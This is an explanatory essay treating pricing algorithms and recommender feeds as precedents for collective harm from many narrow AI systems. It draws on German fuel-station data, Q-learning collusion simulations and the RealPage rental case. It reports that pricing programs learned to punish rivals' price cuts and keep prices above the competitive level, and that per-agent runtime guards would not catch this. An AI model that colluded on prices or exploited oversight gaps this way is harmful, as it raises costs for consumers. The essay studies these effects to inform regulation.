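# Pricing algorithms and recommender feeds as precedents for collective drift from many narrow AI systems

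## The two cases and the question they are asked to answer

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends a seller's prices from data on demand, costs or rivals. A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items each user of an app or website sees. Both are narrow systems, since one produces only prices and the other only lists. But economists have found evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices across a whole market without any agreement among the sellers, and recommenders have changed what large audiences watch and what people make for them. They are the best-documented precedents for a more general worry about AI, that many systems, each doing an ordinary job, may together change a society in ways nobody chose.

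### A petrol station and a video feed

Germany has about 15,000 petrol stations. The average station changed its prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day in early 2024, according to *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), a report on an inquiry by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office. Just before April 2026 the average was 20 to 22, according to *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from opposition members of parliament. Few managers would want to enter a new price by hand every hour or so, but the official counts do not separate changes made by software from those made by managers.

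At a station with such software, the program takes in the wholesale price, the hour, recent sales and the prices at nearby stations. Nearby prices are easy to get because German stations must display any price change within five minutes and fuel apps pick up the data, as the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations* explains. The program is instructed to maximise profit, and it outputs one price for each fuel. If the station across the road raises its price by two cents, the program recalculates, and the forecourt sign may change before any staff notice.

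The second case is the recommender feed in a video app. When a woman finishes a clip about mending bicycles, the recommender has to choose what to show her next. It uses what she has watched, skipped and liked, along with facts about thousands of candidate videos, to predict how likely she is to click on each one, how many seconds she will watch and how likely she is to reply. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company's engineers have chosen, adds up the results and puts the video with the highest total first. This method, called engagement ranking, orders items by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour. A clip that is predicted to hold her attention for 40 seconds can rank above one predicted to hold it for 15, even if an hour later she would have been happier to have watched the shorter one. The calculation doesn't include what other apps are doing,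 or what video makers will film next month once they see which clips did well.

### Prices, margins and joint effects

Suppose two fuel stations face each other across a road, and each pays €1.60 a litre for fuel, tax included. The margin is the price minus the cost per unit sold, so a station that charges €1.68 has a margin of eight cents. Each station sells 120 litres an hour, minus 10 litres for every cent of its own margin, plus 5 litres for every cent of its rival's.

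If both charge €1.68, each sells 80 litres an hour and earns €6.40. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, and a change of one cent either way cuts its earnings to €6.30. This property makes €1.68 the competitive price, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. If both charge €1.72, each sells only 60 litres but earns €7.20. Any price above the competitive one, such as €1.72, is supracompetitive. The competitive price is already above cost, so a healthy margin alone does not show that a price is supracompetitive.

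Without something to hold it up, the €1.72 price would not last, because either station could drop to €1.69 and earn €8.10 an hour for as long as the other stayed where it was. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by responding to one another without an agreement, can hold the price up. Suppose each station goes back to €1.68 as soon as it detects a cut by the other. A cut then earns an extra 90 cents for every hour before the rival reacts, and loses 80 cents for every hour after that. If the rival needs a day to react, the cut first brings in an extra €21.60. If it reacts in five minutes, the gain is under eight cents, and there is hardly any point in cutting. This is why the speed of repricing and the visibility of prices matter so much in what follows, and why transparency, which sounds good for drivers, can also help sellers. Andreas Mundt, the president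 of the Bundeskartellamt, has similarly said that the detailed trading information specialist services publish about wholesale fuel raises the risk that companies tacitly settle on a price above the competitive level.

Real margins are harder to measure than invented ones. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* summarises a study of German petrol prices in which economists at the research institutes ZEW and DICE took the pump price, removed taxes and fees, and subtracted the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading region. The remainder still has to cover wages, rent and local transport, so a change in it over a few weeks is more informative than its level.

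The joint effect is the change that all the systems together cause, compared with a world in which none of them behaved that way. For the two stations, it is four cents a litre at both pumps. For feeds, suppose every video app ranks by viewing time and video makers adapt their work to suit. If one app stopped ranking this way, what people film would change little, because makers would still be filming for the other apps. The effect therefore looks small when measured one app at a time, but the joint effect includes the whole shift in what people film.

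### Making agents safe one at a time

A good deal of AI safety research takes a single agent and asks how to stop it doing damage on the way to its goal. The side-effect penalty is one of the better worked-out answers: a term in an AI system's objective that charges it for changes it causes beyond its task. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

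task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β is the weight on that distance. Their two examples are a vase and an omelette. An agent that has to cross a room quickly might walk straight through a vase. Going round costs it a little time, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and there the reward for the task should outweigh the penalty. A designer who sets β well gets both results without having to list every breakable object in advance.

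Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, and follows both branches forward to catch delayed effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the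 same baseline for the same reasons.

If the software at one of the two petrol stations had such a penalty when both already charged €1.72, doing nothing would mean leaving the price there. The baseline would therefore also be €1.72, and the program could hold the high price indefinitely without penalty. It would have been penalised for each rise on the way up, but its owner wants it to earn a higher margin, so the price rise is more like the eggs than the vase. A penalty large enough to prevent the rise would work against the program's task.

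*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed side effects from groups of agents as an open question, since existing work had studied the effects of one agent's actions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that each move shelves without trouble but, when several carry large shelves at once, block a narrow corridor that people need. In its solution, a central monitor assigns a penalty to the robots' combined behaviour. A second component calculates, for each robot, how much lower the penalty could have been if that robot had acted differently, for instance by carrying a smaller box. It divides the penalty accordingly, and the robots plan again. The method needs an overseer who can see all the robots and already has a model of the harm, and it assumes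 that the harm is no part of the job. A warehouse can meet those conditions, but competing fuel companies have no such common overseer, and the harm in their case, a high price, is what they are trying to achieve.

Safety practice still focuses more on single agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and they named collusion in markets as one of three basic ways groups of agents can fail. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes runtime guards, including one that grants each call to an outside tool only the privileges it needs and another that blocks calls that are hard to reverse. A one-cent price rise would pass both, because the program has permission to set prices and can undo the rise a minute later. Anyone who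 hopes to make a world of AI agents safe by making each agent safe should therefore want to know how this approach has fared where many narrow systems already interact. The answer matters even more to those who take seriously the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI systems replace them, with no single system seizing power.

### Three kinds of remedy

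People have tried to contain the two effects at different levels, and the differences matter more than the legal labels.

A per-system constraint is a limit on one system, set or checked by looking at that system alone. *AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), advises firms that price with a large language model to consider writing "explicit anti-collusion constraints" into the tool and testing how it responds to differently worded prompts. A firm can do both without knowing anything about its competitors' software.

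A uniform design rule legally binds every competitor, but it still regulates each system's inputs or design. The CMA warns all firms to keep rivals' confidential information from influencing their prices, even if a firm never receives that information and only buys recommendations from a supplier who does. An inspector could check compliance firm by firm by looking at each program's inputs. Programs that take in only public prices would pass, including the two that hold their price at €1.72.

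A market-level rule acts on conditions that competitors share, such as timing, data flows, the number of independent deciders, or the joint outcome. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. The German government threatens fines of up to €100,000 for violations. The rule works at market level because all increases happen at the same time, so drivers can compare stations in the afternoon without fearing another increase. It could also be called a design rule, since it binds each station separately.

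A price cap goes further and regulates the outcome itself. On 2 December 2026 the German cabinet approved one for fuel, to run for three months from January if parliament agrees. The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026) reports that a formula will set national maximum prices each weekday from wholesale costs, with a retail markup of at most 15.3 cents a litre on standard petrol (Super E5) and 16.1 cents on diesel. Economists doubt that the cap will do much, according to Koch's *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet* (2026).

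The same division applies to feeds. A platform may lower the weight on replies in its own ranking. A legislature may require every platform to offer a feed that does not use personal data, or it may let outside companies supply the ranking, which changes the number of independent decision-makers.

Actual laws seldom operate at only one level. The Bundesregierung lists the noon rule in a package with two other measures: stronger powers for the cartel office against abusive prices, and faster action after inquiries into a whole sector. The abuse powers examine one firm at a time, by requiring a company with market power that comes under suspicion to justify its own price increases, while a sector inquiry covers the whole trade. If fuel became cheaper after such a package, it would take careful work to tell which part caused the drop.

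### What would count as an answer

The question is whether limits on single systems, or rules for the whole market, contained the effects, meaning that they made the joint effect smaller than it would otherwise have been. This is a stricter test than compliance. Stations obeyed the noon rule almost completely, and the average number of price changes fell from between 20 and 22 a day to six or seven, but that drop does not show whether drivers paid less. ZEW reports that retail margins on petrol rose by about six cents a litre between the two weeks before the reform and the two weeks after. There was war in the Gulf during those weeks and oil prices were volatile, and the Bundesregierung describes a gap between pump and wholesale prices that jumped in early April and then fell back to roughly its late-March level. The size and duration of the rise are therefore open to argument. By December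 most participants at an economics ministry round table wanted the rule abolished, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026).

The cases are interesting as precedents because each system looks innocuous on its own, but critics can fairly reply that some of these systems never were. In a case the CMA decided in 2016, two poster sellers on Amazon formed an ordinary cartel by agreeing not to undercut each other, and used software to carry out the agreement. The American case against the company RealPage is harder to classify. Its central charge is that many competing landlords share software that pools their private data to recommend rents. Each landlord has only bought a product, but rivals' information flows through it, and one might well call it a single system with a great deal of power. Feeds raise the same difficulty more strongly,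 because a single feed may reach a billion people. A limit that one platform sets on its own ranking applies to only one system, but for the people who get most of their news or entertainment there, it may be as good as a rule for the whole market.

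## How separate pricing programs arrive at higher prices

The example of the two petrol stations assumed that each would go back to €1.68 as soon as the other cut its price, but did not explain where that rule came from. A manager could write it into the software, but prices can also end up high when nobody has told a program to keep them there. A program can learn by trial and error to answer price cuts with price cuts, it can misread its own sales figures, or it can reprice faster than its rival.

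### Learning to punish a price cut

Economists had raised the possibility of collusion between algorithms by about 2015, but the debate grew rapidly after a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two pricing programs competed in an artificial market for hundreds of thousands of periods. They could not communicate, were not instructed to collude and started with no information about the market.

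Both used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps score of how well they pay. The score is a table. Each row stands for a situation, called a state, which here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The number in a cell is the program's estimate of all the profit, present and future, that it will earn by charging that price in that state and pricing as well as it can afterwards. With 15 permitted prices there are 225 states and 3,375 cells. After every period the program updates one cell:

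new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

Here s is the old state, p the price charged, π the profit just earned and s′ the new state. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits, and the learning rate α is the weight on new experience. Suppose α is 0.15, the cell holds 6.00, the program has just earned 0.32, and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. The bracket then equals 6.21, and the cell rises to 6.03.

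Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always picked the one that looked best, it would never find out about the others. The chance of a random pick after t periods is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly random picks become rarer. In the main experiment β is four millionths, so the program still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

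Customers follow a standard formula known as logit demand. Seller 1 sells

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units per period, and each unit costs 1 to supply. The final 1 in the formula represents customers who buy from neither seller, and 0.25 measures how different the two products are. A smaller number would mean that customers switch more readily. Solving the formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.22 per period. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92 and earns each of them 0.34.

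The programs' profits ended up much closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measured the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average share ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period, which is over 40% more than the competitive profit.

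High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that a price cut would raise its profit. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which also raises prices. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and so could not have punished a rival, which makes bad learning a likely explanation. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until their programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the programs responded.

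In a case where both programs have settled at 1.78, the demand formula implies that a seller who drops to about 1.60 earns roughly a tenth more for that one period. In the next period, the other program cuts its own price by about 13%, to around 1.54, almost regardless of how deep the first cut was. The first program, whose cut was forced, also prices low in that period, although it is free to go straight back up. Both then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the cut lowers the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs go even lower before recovering, which is what one would expect of a punishment but not of a system merely drifting back to its resting point.

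The programs also priced more or less competitively when punishment could not work. As the weight on future profit fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and about 12% could come from the coarse list of permitted prices alone. Programs without memory did only slightly better than the price list would explain. Adding sellers reduced the share to 64% with three and 56% with four. A competitor that entered and left at random hurt collusion most. The share then fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable.

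### The dispute over realism

The programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle at middling values of α and β. That would be eight years if they repriced every five minutes, or 116 years if they repriced about 20 times a day, as German petrol stations did before the noon rule. Over 116 years, costs, customers and competitors would change many times.

Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open problem, but they note that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in simulation first, as the makers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. To test the second idea, they took programs that had learned to collude and paired them with new partners. The share of extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old partner. The share then recovered in less than a tenth of the original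 time, though a tenth of 116 years is still more than a decade.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, take up a further objection from den Boer and co-authors, who question why a firm would use Q-learning when it is complicated to implement, slow and costly to train, and earns less than simpler pricing methods. Den Boer and co-authors add that collusion appears only if the researcher carefully chooses the state, the discount factor and the rate of experimentation. Across the 10,000 combinations, α and β matter less than this suggests, at least within the range tested, but the discount factor clearly does matter. Other critics found that more advanced algorithms beat Q-learning without colluding, and that Q-learning programs trained outside their eventual market do not collude once they enter it.

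Firms do use methods of this kind, however. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a survey in which vendors described 27% of pricing tools for online sellers as self-learning, though such claims are weak evidence of what the software does. The simulation is better evidence of what pricing programs can learn than of what those in use have learned.

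Large language models may avoid the long learning period, since a seller can ask one for a price without first training it on the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, and later Keppo and colleagues, have examined whether pricing agents built on such models collude in a similar way. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, cite the study by Fish and her co-authors as further numerical evidence of supracompetitive prices. If language models can reach such prices from the start, the objection that learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods does not apply to them, and the wording of a seller's instructions may matter more than any training. The CMA's advice to test differently worded prompts would then matter a good deal in practice.

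Another weak point of the original simulation is that both programs reprice at the same instant, which few real competitors do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the same market but lets each program reprice at random moments. The parameter q is the probability that when one program reprices, the other does so at the same moment. They always reprice together at q = 1 and independently at q = 0.

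The result depended on what price information the programs received. When each received only its rival's average price since its own last change, collusion required a high q. At low values, the programs earned barely more than programs that priced at random, and punishments almost disappeared. But when each program received its rival's current price, collusion remained strong even at q = 0. German petrol stations are much closer to the second situation because their price changes are public within five minutes, so the objection about timing is weak in their case.

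### Programs against people

Human sellers may keep prices up just as well as the programs in these simulations. Small groups of them have long been known to do so without an agreement, so the fair comparison for the programs is with people, not with perfect competition. To make that comparison, Werner put Q-learning programs and 313 recruited participants into the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

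People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new partners each time. In the mixed markets they faced a program that had finished learning, and they knew which seller it was. The average market prices, taken over all three games where people took part, were:

| Programs in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
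| Three | – | 2.26 |

Two programs competing with each other charged almost the monopoly price, a level that pairs of people never approached on average. Pairing one program with one person made no significant difference. In markets with three sellers, the programs' advantage did not last. Groups of people averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, when they did as well as three programs.

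The program that people faced had learned a strategy that game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the round before. Otherwise it charges 1. After a price cut, two copies of it both charge 1 for one round and then return to 4. The strategy may also explain the low price of 1.32 in markets with one program and two people. The program returns to 4 only after all three sellers charge 1 in the same round, which will seldom happen while the two people are still working out what it is doing.

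The 3.97 is hard to generalize from, partly because Werner selected the program and its settings as the best performers from an enormous set of simulations. He reasonably assumed that a firm would do the same. Across all the settings he tried for three sellers, 53% of programs learned to charge the competitive price. With the settings behind the 3.97, the program was also still choosing at random more than a third of the time after 100 million periods. By contrast, the people averaged 2.84 in their third game, after only 42 rounds of practice.

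### High prices from misread data

Many firms use pricing programs much simpler than Q-learning. Such a program fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, picks the price that would earn the most on that curve, and repeats this as new sales come in. It leaves out competitors' prices, either because they are hard to obtain or because the simpler model is easier to run. Baek and colleagues show that two such programs can drive prices up even though neither punishes price cuts or uses the other's prices.

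Suppose each of the two petrol stations uses a program that looks only at its own station's figures. If the rival's price has moved independently, the program correctly estimates that each extra cent loses the station 10 litres an hour, and the two stations settle at €1.68. But if the two prices have always moved together, each extra cent seems to lose only 5 litres, because the rival's increase sends 5 litres back. The program therefore underestimates how much drivers care about price. It estimates hourly sales as 120 litres minus 5 for every cent of margin, so a margin of 12 cents looks most profitable. The resulting price is €1.72, exactly what the two stations would charge if they had a common owner. If the rival's price tends to move by only half a cent for each cent the station adds, the stations settle at just under €1.70.

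Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it requires prices that move together. Earlier studies had to build in that link, for example by having firms run their price experiments in step. Baek and colleagues show that it can arise by itself. Suppose both firms begin by testing prices at random and independently, but around a level that is too low. Each program learns from its data to charge more, so both prices rise. The shared rise enters both sales histories and makes drivers look less sensitive to price, so the programs raise prices further than they should. The bias persists because the prices keep moving in the same direction relative to their past averages.

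In the model, where identical firms' prices end up depends on their average test price, provided the random variation in the early tests is very small and the programs run indefinitely. If the average test price was below the competitive price, both firms finish at the monopoly price. If it was between the competitive and monopoly prices, they stay where they began. Two stations that had tested around €1.66 would end at €1.72, and two that had tested around €1.70 would remain at €1.70. More generally, two firms' prices end up above the competitive price whenever their average test prices are similar enough and lie on the same side of it. This covers at least a quarter of the possible starting points. Simulations with demand figures from the Boston rental market gave the same pattern, and the effect appeared quickly, so the objection about 850,000 periods is much weaker here.

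The questionable assumption is that firms experiment once and then stop. Wu and Zeevi study the same kind of program, which they call oblivious, but let it keep adding small random changes to its price. If the experimenting tails off, final prices can vary widely even under identical settings. In three such runs, one pair of sellers finished near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between. If the experimenting continues at a steady rate, each program eventually learns from the independent variation how its customers actually respond, and prices become competitive. The experimenting costs the sellers some profit, since a randomly chosen price is usually not the best one.

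In one model, a seller whose program takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one whose program does not, and once every seller's program accounts for rivals' prices, prices settle at the competitive level. This is a good argument against expecting misread data to keep prices high where rivals' prices are free to download, as they are for German fuel. It is less persuasive where those prices are private or expensive to collect.

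Seeing rivals' prices restores competition here, whereas it allowed the Q-learning programs to collude, because the programs differ in how much they count future profit. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers choose whatever earns most in the next period, so they have no reason to punish a rival's price cut. A program that puts a weight of 0.95 on the future can use the same information to punish price cuts and make them unprofitable.

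Q-learning programs can also reach high prices by accident. Conjeaud and colleagues study programs with no memory, whose table has a single row, and explain how this happens when there are only two prices. While both programs charge the low price, its score falls. The high price's score stays the same, because a program updates only the score of the price it has just charged, so the low price's score eventually drops below it. If both programs reprice together, they switch to the high price at the same time, profit from it, and stay there until a random experiment with the low price sets off another round of cuts. If they reprice at different times, the first to raise its price gains nothing, because its rival is still charging the low price. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, this kind of high pricing almost disappeared when the programs updated independently. Hartline (2026), in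 *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, relates such programs to a rule of always choosing whatever has earned the most so far. That rule can leave a seller with high "regret", meaning that it earns much less than the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Some proposals for auditing pricing programs check for high regret.

### When one seller reprices faster

Prices can rise even if every seller understands its customers perfectly and cares only about its own profit. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that this can happen just because one seller reprices more often than another.

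Hourly prices for allergy medicines were collected from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them only in the early hours of Sunday. After one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The slower retailers may have had other reasons to charge more, such as more loyal customers, but differences in shipping costs did not seem to explain much of the gap.

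Their worked example shows why a slow seller would give up undercutting. Each of two sellers has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1. If instead one sets its price at the start of the week and the other has software that reacts at once, the fast seller's best price is always halfway between 1 and the slow seller's price. Knowing this, the slow seller does best by charging 1.50, and the fast one then charges 1.25. The slow seller earns 1.125 and the fast one about 1.56, so both earn more than before, while customers lose by paying higher prices.

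At those prices, the slow seller would earn more by cutting its price from 1.50 to 1.20, but only while its rival stayed at 1.25. It would then sell 1.05 units and earn 1.26. The rival's software will reprice to 1.10 almost immediately, leaving the slow seller with sales of 0.9 units and earnings of 1.08, less than it earned before the cut. Because the slow seller can't stay cheaper than its rival long enough to profit, it stops trying. The fast seller picks the price that earns it the most at that moment, which requires no intent to punish or collude.

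The effect is smaller when the speed advantage is smaller. If half the week's customers arrive before the fast seller can react, prices are 1.20 and 1.10. The slow seller earns less than its rival, but buying software to match the rival's speed would reduce its profit further, because prices would return to 1 if both could reprice equally often. In this example, where the slow seller earns 1.08, it would give up as much as 8% of the competitive profit to avoid having the same speed as its rival. Differences in speed can therefore last, which makes Conjeaud and colleagues' results less reassuring. Irregular timing makes it harder for some programs to learn to collude, but a permanent difference in speed can raise prices without any learning.

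Prices can go even higher when both sellers have fast software that follows a formula based on the other's price. In the same example, suppose each sets its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's. Both prices settle at 1.50, the full collusive level, and neither seller can gain by switching to a different formula. An inspector who read either formula would find nothing that looks like a threat. But the theory doesn't predict that sellers will choose these formulas. Such simple formulas can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, and Brown and MacKay rely on a simulated learning process to argue that high prices are more likely. If the formulas are badly chosen, prices may not settle at all. In 2011 one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of repricing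 raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised the five retailers' average prices by 5% and their profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. These figures come from a model fitted to the retailers' prices and market shares, and nobody has observed the same retailers without the software.

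## What happened where pricing software spread

To study the effects of pricing software in real markets, economists need sellers' price records from before and after they adopted it. German petrol stations come close to providing these. They have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013, and according to trade publications, machine-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the database in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of how the spread of such software affected competition.

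### German petrol stations

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use pricing software, so the economists had to infer adoption from each station's pricing. Two of the four, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. The economists tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to a rival's price change, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They then looked for the week in which each measure changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other.

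About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Some of these changes must have coincided by chance, but chance coincidences would not cluster in the months when the software came onto the market. The four habits don't include the price level, so a station doesn't count as an adopter merely because its prices rose.

Comparing adopters with other stations would still not show that the software raised margins, because a well-run station, or one in a neighbourhood that is getting richer, may be more likely both to buy software and to raise its margin. The economists therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted. If most of a brand's stations adopt, head office has probably subsidised the software,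 for reasons that have little to do with any one station's local conditions. But head office may have changed other things too, and if a brand bought the software as part of a general plan to charge more, this method would attribute the whole increase to the software. As a check, a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the quality of local broadband instead, since most of the software runs over the internet. The estimated effects were similar but somewhat larger.

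Clark and Ershov found that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by roughly 15% on average, but the effect depended on whether local competitors also adopted it. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of them adopted the software. When all had adopted it, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. A study that covered only stations whose rivals had no software would therefore have found no effect.

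Margins rose in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. This pattern held in all of these versions and is more certain than the size of the increase. A 2020 version by Assad put the increase at 28%, and the 2021 draft put it at 38%. An announcement of a talk by Ershov from MSI, a marketing research institute, gave a figure of 30% for markets of two or three stations (MSI 2024). The method for identifying adopters also changed. The 2021 draft tracked three habits of the stations and classed about 30% of stations as adopters.

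Two more findings in the 2021 draft bear on why margins rose. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. And once both stations in a two-station market had the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately with cuts of its own, but no more likely to follow price increases.

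This looks like the punishment that Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulation, though no petrol station could have run as many rounds of trial and error in a year as those programs did. Commercial programs train on past prices and sales before they start, which may explain part of the difference. Brown and MacKay's fast seller would also respond instantly to every price cut, without learning or intending to punish, and Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. The year's delay is therefore better evidence of learning than the instant responses are.

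The data also don't show which program each station used. Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, reports (2024) that German stations widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If both stations in a two-station town bought it, the higher margins might come from one program setting both stations' prices rather than from two programs reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which program each station uses. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company in their study.

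### How RealPage's software priced apartments

The supplier of pricing software is known in the American rental market, where RealPage has long dominated the business of recommending rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied how programs from RealPage and its main competitor affected rents. Kim works at Boston College and Calder-Wang at Wharton, whose Zell Lurie Real Estate Center supported the research.

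The fullest public account of the software is the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which mainly concerns YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. According to the complaint, landlords who used these programs agreed to share data that RealPage updated every night. The data included each lease's length, the rent after discounts and when the apartment would become free, as well as how many people had visited or applied. Most of this does not appear in rental advertisements. RealPage combined it with the same data from competing landlords and used an algorithm to send each landlord recommended rents every day. RealPage told one landlord that it could use competitors' data to find where a $50 increase was possible on a given day instead of $10.

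Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made accepting easy and declining slow. It also alleges that RealPage pushed clients to turn on automatic approval of recommendations, used its own pricing advisers as a check on property managers, and built "guardrails" into its programs to limit price decreases. A 2014 RealPage presentation, reproduced by Calder-Wang and Kim, shows a manager's screen with two options, to accept the rates or to review them. Managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of recommendations.

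RealPage denies that it fixes prices. In its published FAQ, quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage stresses that landlords may follow, change or ignore a recommendation, and that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. It says the pooled data are aggregated and anonymised, and help the software estimate how sensitive renters are to price. RealPage settled the federal case before trial in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing.

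The rents the software recommends depend on whether that estimate describes one building's tenants or those of all its clients. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that a single building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3% of its tenants, many of them to other apartments nearby. If all the professionally managed buildings in their data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%. Software that used a figure for all its clients together would therefore recommend rents above the competitive level it would recommend using the single-building figure. Outsiders don't know which kind of figure RealPage's programs used.

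### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied the question using annual rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out who used which program and when they started. In 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, with a third of the apartments, had pricing software, and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

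In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, buildings that used pricing software charged nearly 4% less than comparable buildings that did not. By 2015, in the recovery, they charged almost 3% more and had slightly more empty apartments. Landlords without the software were apparently slow to notice both the fall in demand and its return. The evidence is stronger for rents than for occupancy. Buildings with the software should have been fuller in 2009, but the evidence that they were is weak, and in the preferred estimate the difference could be due to chance. The data also record only each building's management company as of 2019, so the study counts some buildings as users before they used the software. That should make the differences look smaller than they were.

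A program that reacts quickly to strong demand would have raised rents in the recovery even without coordinating landlords, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. In census tracts where half of the apartments used YieldStar, its users charged about 2% more than in tracts where hardly any did, and their occupancy was two percentage points lower. For users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing program that RealPage bought in December 2017, the differences were 3.6% and nearly three points. If rents were higher only because these neighbourhoods were popular, the buildings should have been fuller. The share of nearby apartments that used the other program made no clear difference. The results were weaker when the economists compared postcodes, which are larger than census tracts.

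Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, proposes a similar comparison as evidence for the courts. If landlords have agreed to let a supplier coordinate them, the average price charged by users of its program should rise with the share of competitors who also use it, whereas without an agreement the average should not change with that share. Calder-Wang and Kim are more cautious about what the comparison proves, because costs might also have risen faster for buildings in neighbourhoods where the software is widely used.

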